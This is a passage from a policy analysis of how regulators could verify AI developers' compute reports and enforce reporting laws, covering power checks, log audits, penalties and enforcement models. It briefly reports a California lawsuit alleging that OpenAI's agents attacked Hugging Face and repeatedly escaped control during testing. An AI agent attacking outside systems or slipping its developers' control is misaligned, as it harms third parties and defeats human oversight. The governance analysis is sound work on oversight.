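A regulator with access to a manufacturer's invoices could count almost exactly how many chips each buyer received, but outsiders have to estimate. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Epoch AI based its estimate of global AI compute on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable.

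Even accurate paperwork can lead a regulator to misjudge capacity. Lau and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. An estimate based on the approvals would have counted chips that the buyers did not have. Buyers can also resell chips, store them or rent them out, so a regulator needs to know where the chips are now.

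Software can help a regulator check where chips are. A server at a known place sends a chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This is accurate enough to test whether a chip is in the declared region, but not to identify the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use. Sales and location records together show how much computing capacity a group has, but not whether it has carried out a training run.

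### Power supply and construction

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, while the 120,000 H100s in the earlier reporting example would use about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a day at 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers estimate a data centre's power and compute from satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment.

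This public record is incomplete. When Epoch AI launched its database, the 13 large American sites in it held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A regulator that can demand electricity bills would have better evidence. Electricity meters are accurate, but their readings cannot show whether the power was used for AI training or for other heavy computing, such as weather simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power data would produce false alarms.

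### A power check on one declared run

Suppose a company declares one training run in a quarter, with the same figures as in the earlier reporting example: 2 × 10^26 operations on 120,000 H100s at a single site, in 48 days at 40% utilisation. The regulator knows that the site has a 200-megawatt grid connection. The check needs these assumptions:

- The site has no other power supply, and it can run at full power for all 90 days.
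- Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power that the computing equipment uses, the range Epoch AI gives.
- Each H100, with its share of the servers and network, needs 1.2 kilowatts. This is the ratio in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates 237 megawatts for the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, although that site uses Google's own chips.
- Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and no developer gets more than 60% of the peak.

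To remove the overheads, the regulator divides 200 megawatts by 1.5 and by 1.2, which leaves 133 to 167 megawatts for computing equipment. At 1.2 kilowatts each, that is enough for 111,000 to 139,000 chips, so the declared 120,000 is plausible.

A 90-day quarter has 7.776 million seconds. The most compute the site could deliver is therefore

139,000 × 10^15 × 0.6 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

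The declared run is less than a third of this maximum, so it passes the check. But the site could have performed many more operations than the company declared. In 90 days, 120,000 chips provide 259 million chip-hours, and the declared run used 139 million. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 120 million would be enough for a second run of 1.7 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. The regulator cannot tell from the power supply whether the company used those hours for a second run, for experiments or for customers, or left the chips idle.

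The check is better at exposing a hidden cluster. If the company had declared only 40,000 H100s, the site should have drawn no more than 72 megawatts, even with the highest overheads. If the electricity bill showed an average of 140 megawatts, the regulator would have reason to ask for an explanation.

The result depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the site in the example could deliver up to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a quarter, nearly three times as much. A regulator should therefore get the chip types from sales records before relying on a power estimate. It should also use metered consumption where possible, because data centres typically draw an average of only 60% to 80% of their capacity.

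### Logs and on-site audits

To find out what happened to the other 120 million chip-hours, an auditor needs the cluster's logs, which record the jobs that ran on each chip and when. The auditor can check that the jobs and idle time add up to the hours the installed chips could have provided, then match the large jobs to the declared models. With access to a model's design and training data, the auditor can also make a second estimate of the operations. If the logs are complete and utilisation is measured, the remaining error should be well within the 30% that the European Commission allows, and most of the dispute would be about which operations count.

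An audit can confirm a particular training run, but its main weakness is that the developer keeps the logs. Under one proposed safeguard, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used between them. An inspector then chooses one interval and repeats the training to see whether it produces the next saved copy. Repeating an hour of the declared run would take 120,000 chip-hours, or about $282,000 at the March 2026 rental price, and a ten-minute interval would cost about $47,000. Researchers have not yet shown that such methods are secure and efficient enough for frontier models, so an auditor today would rely mainly on ordinary records and interviews.

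In a corporate group, the auditor's right of access has to cover every affiliate that trains models or owns chips. An auditor who could visit only Lab could not compare the design of Lab's model with Cloud's logs.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees can reveal what no meter records, such as an undeclared run, a decision to label training as an experiment, or a second set of figures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as one of its four routes to verification, because this protection would let employees credibly confirm or dispute their employers' claims.

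The likely error in an employee's report is hard to estimate because the report is testimony rather than measurement. An engineer may know that a run took place but not how much compute it used, or may misunderstand why the company left it out. A regulator should use such a report to decide which logs to request. The confidential channel for workers that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2024 would cost little, but a regulator cannot count on anyone using it.

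### What chips could verify themselves

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. The table lists the ones that matter most for checking a compute report.

| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours, chip types and networking | Available now |
| Visits to data centres | Installed chips and logs | Available now |
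| Power monitoring | Approximate size and activity of a site | Available now for rough estimates |
| Chip registry and software location checks | Who holds which chips, and where | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Signed statements from a secure part of the chip | Which program ran | Needs research before use on large clusters |
| Repeating sampled parts of a training run | Whether training happened as declared | Needs research |
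| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Total operations performed | Needs research |

The last method would come closest to measuring what a compute report declares. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, and a cooperative developer could share the readings. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, not for checking an owner who wants to mislead a regulator. The study cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

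These ratings are one researcher's judgement of the published literature, and other estimates vary widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts' views on hardware checks between rival states range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can enter buildings and demand records. The study concludes that domestic reporting rules can work with methods that exist or nearly do, so a legislature does not need to wait for new chips.

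### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Cloud customers may object to a provider telling the government what they do with rented chips. Egan and Heim reply that the provider already holds the usage data and does not need to look at customers' code. Their reply is convincing for reports of billed chip-hours, but less so for identity checks, which require new information about a customer's owners, or for classifiers that infer what a customer is doing. A high threshold would limit the intrusion to a few very large customers, most of them companies.

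Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection to audits. Logs can reveal how a developer trains its models, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. As with security plans, officials could read the logs on the company's premises and take away only totals and a list of discrepancies. The company would still have to trust these officials, so the law should bar them from working for its competitors for some time afterwards.

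Inspections also take a lot of labour and cannot continue all year, so a regulator could check only a random sample of jobs. Suppose a group's logs list 40 large jobs in a quarter, including four reportable training jobs that the group has mislabelled as experiments. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one job is mislabelled, the chance falls to 25%. Spot checks are therefore more likely to detect repeated misreporting than a single false entry. The auditor can improve the odds by examining the largest jobs first and sampling the rest.

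An auditor who samples jobs from the logs cannot find one that the group has deleted. To detect deletions, the auditor has to compare the total hours in the logs with the installed chips and the electricity bills. The power check is therefore worth doing, even though it cannot identify a particular run.

### What a small regulator could do

If five groups had to report, an analyst could compare each group's declared runs with its chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use every quarter, and ask about large gaps. Once a year, a small team could visit one site from each group, chosen at short notice, and examine a sample of jobs. If each group's quarterly comparison took one person a week and each visit took three people two weeks, the total would be 50 person-weeks a year, slightly more than one full-time job. The regulator would also need to hire engineers who have run large clusters,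 at least for the visits.

The regulator should first ask for records that the group did not write. For a run on rented chips, that means the cloud company's bill. For a run in the group's own data centre, it means the chip manufacturer's invoices and the electricity supplier's meter readings. If the data centre is abroad, the regulator may have no right to enter it, but can require the domestic reporting entity to produce these documents and the run's logs as a condition of accepting its report.

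## What happens when penalties for not reporting are rarely applied?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced a penalty against an AI developer for failing to report under the frontier AI laws in force. The laws are new and most filings are secret, so developers may be complying, or officials may not have checked. Economists have studied a similar puzzle in pollution and tax law, where many companies report even though fines are small and rare.

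### When does a fine deter?

The usual starting point is a comparison that the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. A company has a financial reason to report if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that it will have to pay a penalty for staying silent, F is the size of the penalty, and G is what it gains from silence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would owe $10,000 a day, up to $3.65 million a year. If the chance of paying were 5%, the expected penalty for a full year would be $182,500. A large developer's group has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year, so the expected penalty is about 0.05% of a year's spending. At the March 2026 rental price, $182,500 would be enough to rent 100,000 H100 chips for 47 minutes.

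Staying silent may also save a developer little money. The earlier estimate for a full compute report was about $50,000 a year in staff time, and a registration form should cost less. But secrecy can be worth much more. When xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, it called such data "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer might also stay silent to avoid other duties, such as audits, that would follow once officials knew the law covered it.

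Reporting is cheaper than not reporting when the chance of a penalty is greater than G divided by F. The table shows this threshold for a full year without reporting.

| Gain from silence | Chance needed at $10,000 a day | Chance needed at $1 million a day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $50,000 | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| $1 million | 27% | 0.27% |
| $20 million | Impossible | 5.5% |

The last column matters because the bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. That penalty applies to any breach of "this section", which includes the registration duty, according to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, so on its face it covers a failure to register. A developer would argue that the specific $10,000 penalty replaces the general one, since Congress would otherwise have had little reason to write it. The government could answer that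 the $10,000 is a fixed sum, while the $1 million is a maximum that a judge can reduce. Both readings are reasonable, and Congress could settle the matter by adding that the smaller penalty applies "in addition to" the larger one.

The same section lets the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to comply. Because developers must register to operate, an injunction could stop an unregistered developer from doing business. A group with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so even a short stoppage would cost it far more than the registration fine.

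A developer is penalized only if officials notice the breach, decide to bring a case and win it, so the chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of each step. For a large developer that doesn't register, those might be 95%, 10% and 55%, which gives about 5%. Perfect detection would raise the result only to 5.5%, while a government that brought cases over nine in ten of the breaches it noticed would raise it to 47%. More inspectors would therefore do little about missing reports, but they would help much more with false compute figures, because the main difficulty there is noticing the breach.

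### What the laws allow

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission | The breach must be intentional or negligent |
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Applies only to large developers |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
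| SB 315, Illinois | $3 million per violation | State attorney general | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act, South Korea | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Ministry of Science and ICT | For risk-management duties, only after a company ignores a corrective order |
| Defense Production Act surveys | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Federal prosecutors | The failure must be wilful |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | $10,000 a day for not registering; up to $1 million a day per violation in general | Federal and participating state attorneys general | Not yet law |

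The European maximum is the only one that grows with the size of the company. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, so even a 5% chance of the full fine means an expected fine of €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or incomplete answers to a formal request. It is unclear whose turnover counts when the provider is part of a corporate group. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", and a group whose provider is a small sales company could argue that only that company's turnover matters. EU competition law treats companies under common control as a single undertaking, and the Commission would probably press for the same approach here.

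California's SB 53 does not make each day a separate violation, so a developer that withholds a document for a year might face a maximum penalty of $1 million in total. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue under SB 315, according to a summary on Mondaq, which also lists a yearly disclosure statement among the law's duties.

The Defense Production Act, the basis for the abandoned federal reporting rule, has a small fine but a stronger enforcement procedure. If a company ignores a survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to order an answer. The Federal Register's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) explains that a company that defies the court is in contempt. Courts can impose contempt fines that grow until the company obeys. The criminal penalty requires proof that the failure was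 wilful. General federal sentencing law seems to raise the maximum fine for a company from $10,000 to $200,000, or to twice what it gained from the offence if that is more.

BIS also treats an answer as inadequate if it gives only totals where the survey asked for details, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer is no excuse. But BIS may exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. A group could put a training run in a new subsidiary and ask for that exemption, although BIS could refuse or send the survey to the parent.

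### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the California attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". No penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows how hard it can be to prove a breach when the developer writes its own standard. A compute threshold with a fixed counting rule would mostly avoid this problem.

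In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still become relevant, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law.

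The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesman said the company had published technical reports and would keep engaging with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

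California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people the company misled, which could make the total far higher. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. By naming both companies, the state avoided having to decide in advance which part of the group was responsible.

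Other state officials have turned to older laws. A coalition of attorneys general cited consumer-protection and privacy statutes when it demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These laws give prosecutors familiar powers, but an attorney general would struggle to use them against a developer that left a training run out of a report but misled no customer.

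Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* adds that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. This is evidence that developers delay bad news, but it does not prove that they report late to the government, because incident reports to California are confidential and some of the incidents may fall outside the legal definition.

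Elsewhere, enforcement has barely begun. The European AI Office has sent formal requests for information but has announced no fines. South Korea's ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so it should not fine anyone before 22 January 2027. In the United States, no subpoena from the 2024 pilot survey of AI developers has become public. By November 2025, California's attorney general had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These hires should help more with detecting false figures than with detecting missing documents, which officials can notice without technical expertise.

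### Why companies may comply without fines

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American factories seemed to obey pollution rules much of the time, even though inspections and fines were rare. His article *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* describes a regulator that rarely inspects companies with a good record and treats them leniently. It moves companies that fail an inspection to a watch list, where it inspects them often and fines violations. They can leave the list only by complying.

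Suppose that reporting costs a developer $1.2 million a year, mostly in lost secrecy, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million. Each year, the regulator checks 10% of ordinary developers and 50% of those on a watch list. If it finds that an ordinary developer hasn't reported, it puts the developer on the list but doesn't fine it. If it finds that a listed developer hasn't reported, it imposes the full fine. A listed developer comes off the list if the regulator checks it and finds a proper report.

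A listed developer will report even though its expected fine of $500,000 is too small to satisfy the simple deterrence condition, because reporting also gives it a 50% chance of leaving the list. If the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, being off the list is worth about $1.9 million, and the chance of leaving is worth about $840,000. Adding the avoided fine brings the benefit of reporting to about $1.34 million, which exceeds the cost. The developer therefore reports until the regulator takes it off the list, and no one ever pays a fine.

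This result is less reassuring for compute reporting than for pollution control. Once off the list, the developer in the example stops reporting again for ten years on average, then reports for about two. A factory that complies a sixth of the time still pollutes less, but a regulator that learns of only a sixth of frontier training runs could miss the most important ones.

With only a few developers, the regulator can check everyone every year. If a year on the watch list also cost $1.4 million in extra audits and delays, not reporting would save a developer $1.2 million now and cost it $1.26 million in today's money a year later. The developer would always report, again without anyone paying a fine. But the law has to authorise the extra audits. The FRONTIER Act comes close. It would let the Under Secretary order an additional outside assessment of a very large developer at any time, but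 only for listed purposes, such as validating earlier findings or monitoring changes in risk, and responding to a missed filing is not one of them.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell studied a related way to save on enforcement in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, people who break a rule can admit it and pay a reduced penalty, or stay quiet and risk the full one. If staying quiet carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, a reduced penalty just below $200,000 makes admission cheaper on average. Deterrence hardly changes, and the government no longer has to investigate those who come forward.

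Under compute reporting rules, a company that confessed would usually be admitting to a missed or inaccurate report, since the training itself is legal. When enforcement is rare, the penalty reduction for confessing has to be large. At a 5% chance of punishment, a company would gain by confessing only if the reduced penalty was less than a twentieth of the full one. The company also has to know that its report was wrong and trust the regulator to apply the reduced penalty.

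### What field experiments found

The best experimental evidence on false reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

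Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The new arrangements made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, although the legal limits and fines had not changed.

The FRONTIER Act would keep much of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A large developer would choose and pay the auditor who checks whether it follows its safety framework. The bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again would still have the same incentive to be lenient as in Gujarat. False reports might be fewer, because auditors of AI developers have reputations to protect.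 If Congress added compute figures to these audits, the regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from developers' fees.

In a later Gujarat experiment (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors were better at finding the worst polluters when they chose which plants to visit, and the researchers estimated that this discretion reduced pollution three times as much as random inspection. This supports checking the largest and most suspicious computing jobs first, as long as officials are honest.

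Kjetil Telle ran a smaller experiment with Norway's environmental regulator. Inspectors visiting in person found more violations than companies admitted in self-audits. Announcing more frequent inspections had no effect, but companies complied much better after an inspection. Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied about 40,000 Danish taxpayers and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks also reported to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Cloud bills and chip invoices could provide a similar check on the compute that companies report.

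All four studies involved hundreds of companies or thousands of people, none of whom could opt out of the system by arguing that a technical threshold did not cover them. The studies are better evidence about how to check reports than about how a few powerful developers would react to a fine.

### How other reporting duties have fared

New York City's bias-audit law shows the risk of letting companies decide whether a duty applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer could decide that its tool did not influence decisions enough to be covered. Fines start at $500. The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received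 two in two years. A state audit in 2025 found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one problem in total.

Frontier developers are far fewer and easier to identify, but the same ambiguity could arise. A developer missing from the FRONTIER Act's public list may have broken the law, or may have spent too little to be covered, such as $900 million, and outsiders cannot see how much it spent.

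The American duty to report the real owners of companies failed because the government dropped it. The duty covered about 32 million mostly small companies, with civil penalties of roughly $600 a day and possible prison terms. Well under half had filed when a court blocked the rule in December 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury said that it would not enforce the duty against American companies, and then exempted them. The case is more useful as evidence about governments than about AI developers, which are far fewer and better known than the companies covered. A new administration ended the duty for most companies without a vote in Congress, despite heavy penalties in the statute.

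Country-by-country tax reporting is a closer comparison, because it applies to large groups that tax officials already know. Penalties can be trivial for groups of this size. In Britain, the fine for a late report is £300 plus £60 a day, or about £22,000 for a whole year. There is no good public count of how many groups fail to file. If most do file, the fines can hardly be the main reason. More plausibly, groups file because the same officials examine their taxes every year and can prolong those examinations, much as in Harrington's model. An AI regulator with no other powers over developers would lack that influence.

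Australia's greenhouse-gas reporting scheme covers several hundred corporate groups. The law allows fines of several hundred thousand Australian dollars, but the regulator relies mainly on audits and agreed corrections, and it publishes the totals of the larger emitters. Large emitters are hard to overlook, so missing reports have been a smaller problem than inaccurate ones. In the scheme's early years, the national audit office found errors in most of the reports it examined and significant errors in about a sixth. A compute regulator should likewise expect most developers to file and many of the first figures to need correction.

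The closest comparison is American merger notification. Companies must notify two federal agencies before completing a large merger, then wait while officials review it. They report around 2,000 deals in a typical recent year. In 2025, the penalty for failing to notify or wait was $53,088 a day, about five times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for not registering. The agencies bring only a few penalty cases a year, and they usually don't seek a fine for a company's first accidental failure if it files promptly afterwards. In January 2025, three oil companies paid a record $5.6 million in total because one buyer had taken control of a business too early.

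Companies generally report large mergers even when fines for not reporting are rare. A large merger is hard to hide, lawyers on both sides check whether notice is due, and neither side wants to complete a deal that a court might undo. A frontier training run is also large and planned well in advance, but it can take place entirely inside one group, with no public announcement and no other company involved except perhaps a cloud provider. The merger record therefore suggests that reporting rates can be high even when fines are rare, but mainly for training runs that outsiders would eventually discover.

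### How harsh penalties can backfire

If fines are rarely applied, a legislature may want to make them very large to compensate. Raising the fine costs less than hiring inspectors and, in a simple model of deterrence, works just as well at getting companies to report. In practice, however, large penalties can change what companies report and what they hide.

Banks are the standard example of over-reporting. Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavy fines for missing suspicious transactions make banks report too many, until investigators can no longer tell which ones matter. This danger is modest for compute notices. A developer that expects to use 0.8 × 10^26 operations might notify the regulator to be safe, and the regulator would receive a few extra notices that could help it revise the threshold. The problem is worse for incident reports, because developers might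 report hundreds of trivial faults along with one serious loss of control.

Concealment is the more serious risk. Suppose a penalty of $1 million a day runs from the date of an inaccurate report, and the developer discovers the error after 200 days. If it confesses, it could owe $200 million. If it hides the error for the rest of the year and faces a 5% chance of paying for all 365 days, its expected penalty is $18.25 million. On financial grounds alone, it would do better to keep quiet, and perhaps to restrict who can see the logs. To make confession cheaper, the regulator would have to reduce the accrued penalty by more than 90%.

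Officials and judges can also be reluctant to impose very large fines, so raising a fine can make it less likely to be applied. A regulator that could only fine a developer $365 million or do nothing would probably do nothing about a report that was a week late. This is a reason not to apply the maximum to every mistake, but the maximum can still be high for a group that deliberately hides a training run.

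### Which remedies fit a few large developers?

Under H.R. 9183, the bill on data centres' environmental reports, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask an operator that missed a report to fix the problem, and could impose a penalty if nothing arrived within six months of the due date. The penalty would depend on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no dollar amount, according to Broadband Breakfast. Asking for a correction first is sensible, but six months is too slow for frontier training. In the earlier example of a 48-day run, notice under the European approach was due on 15 June and the company released the model on 1 December. With a six-month wait, the first possible fine would come two weeks after release. A regulator for compute could instead send a reminder the day after a missed deadline and allow seven days to correct the failure.

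A daily fine for late reports should start automatically. Under the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general has to sue to collect even the $10,000 daily fine, so the chance of a penalty could stay low even for an obvious breach. A $10,000 fine that a developer will almost certainly have to pay deters more than a $100,000 fine with a 5% chance of being imposed. American law may limit this remedy, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* requires a jury trial for some civil penalties that agencies used to impose themselves. Late filing is unlike the fraud in that case, but Congress would be wise to let companies contest the fine in court.

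The fine should depend on the size of the group. Australian tax law does this by multiplying ordinary late-filing penalties by 500 for the largest groups. Turnover is the usual measure of size, but the start-up in the earlier threshold example would count as small by that measure, despite its heavy AI spending. A daily fine could instead be set at 0.01% of the group's average yearly AI spending, which would be about $33,000 for a group at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold and $333,000 for one at $10 billion. Groups would then have to file their spending totals as well as calculate them.

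Fines for late reports don't address false figures, so a named officer should certify each report. BIS surveys already require an authorising official to certify that the answers are complete and correct, to the best of the respondent's knowledge. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. With certification, a specific person has to ask questions before signing and cannot easily claim afterwards to have known nothing about the report. In a corporate group, that officer would depend on figures from other subsidiaries and should get a signed statement from each. The law should also protect honest estimates, or officers will attach long qualifications to every figure.

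Publishing the names of non-filers costs little, and it should work better for a few well-known developers than for thousands of employers. But this requires a reliable list of who has to file, which the FRONTIER Act would not provide. Congress could fix this by requiring every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to submit either a registration or a one-line declaration that its group is below the financial thresholds. Submitting neither would then be a clear breach, as would missing a quarterly confirmation of inactivity under the BIS proposal.

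A developer that finds its own error should pay little or no penalty if it corrects the report within, say, 30 days and before the regulator asks. A group that keeps making the same error should not get this reduction, since it could then file bad estimates and fix them later. Many early greenhouse-gas reports contained errors, so developers would probably use this leniency more than any other remedy.

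The strongest sanction is to make filing a condition of operating, as the FRONTIER Act does for registration. But a court might hesitate to shut down a service with millions of users because its owner had not filed a report. A condition on the next training run would be easier to enforce. The group could keep its existing models running but could not start another run above the threshold until it had filed. Cloud providers could enforce this on rented chips by asking for a filing receipt, but stopping a group that owns its data centres would still take a court order.

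Someone also has to be willing to use these powers. The FRONTIER Act reduces its dependence on any one administration by letting participating state attorneys general sue for the same penalties, a safeguard that ownership reporting lacked. States must normally notify the federal government first, and they cannot sue a developer over the same violations while a federal case is pending. If the federal Attorney General sues after a state does, the state's case is paused until the federal one ends, and it can resume only if there was no binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore leave the states with nothing to pursue.
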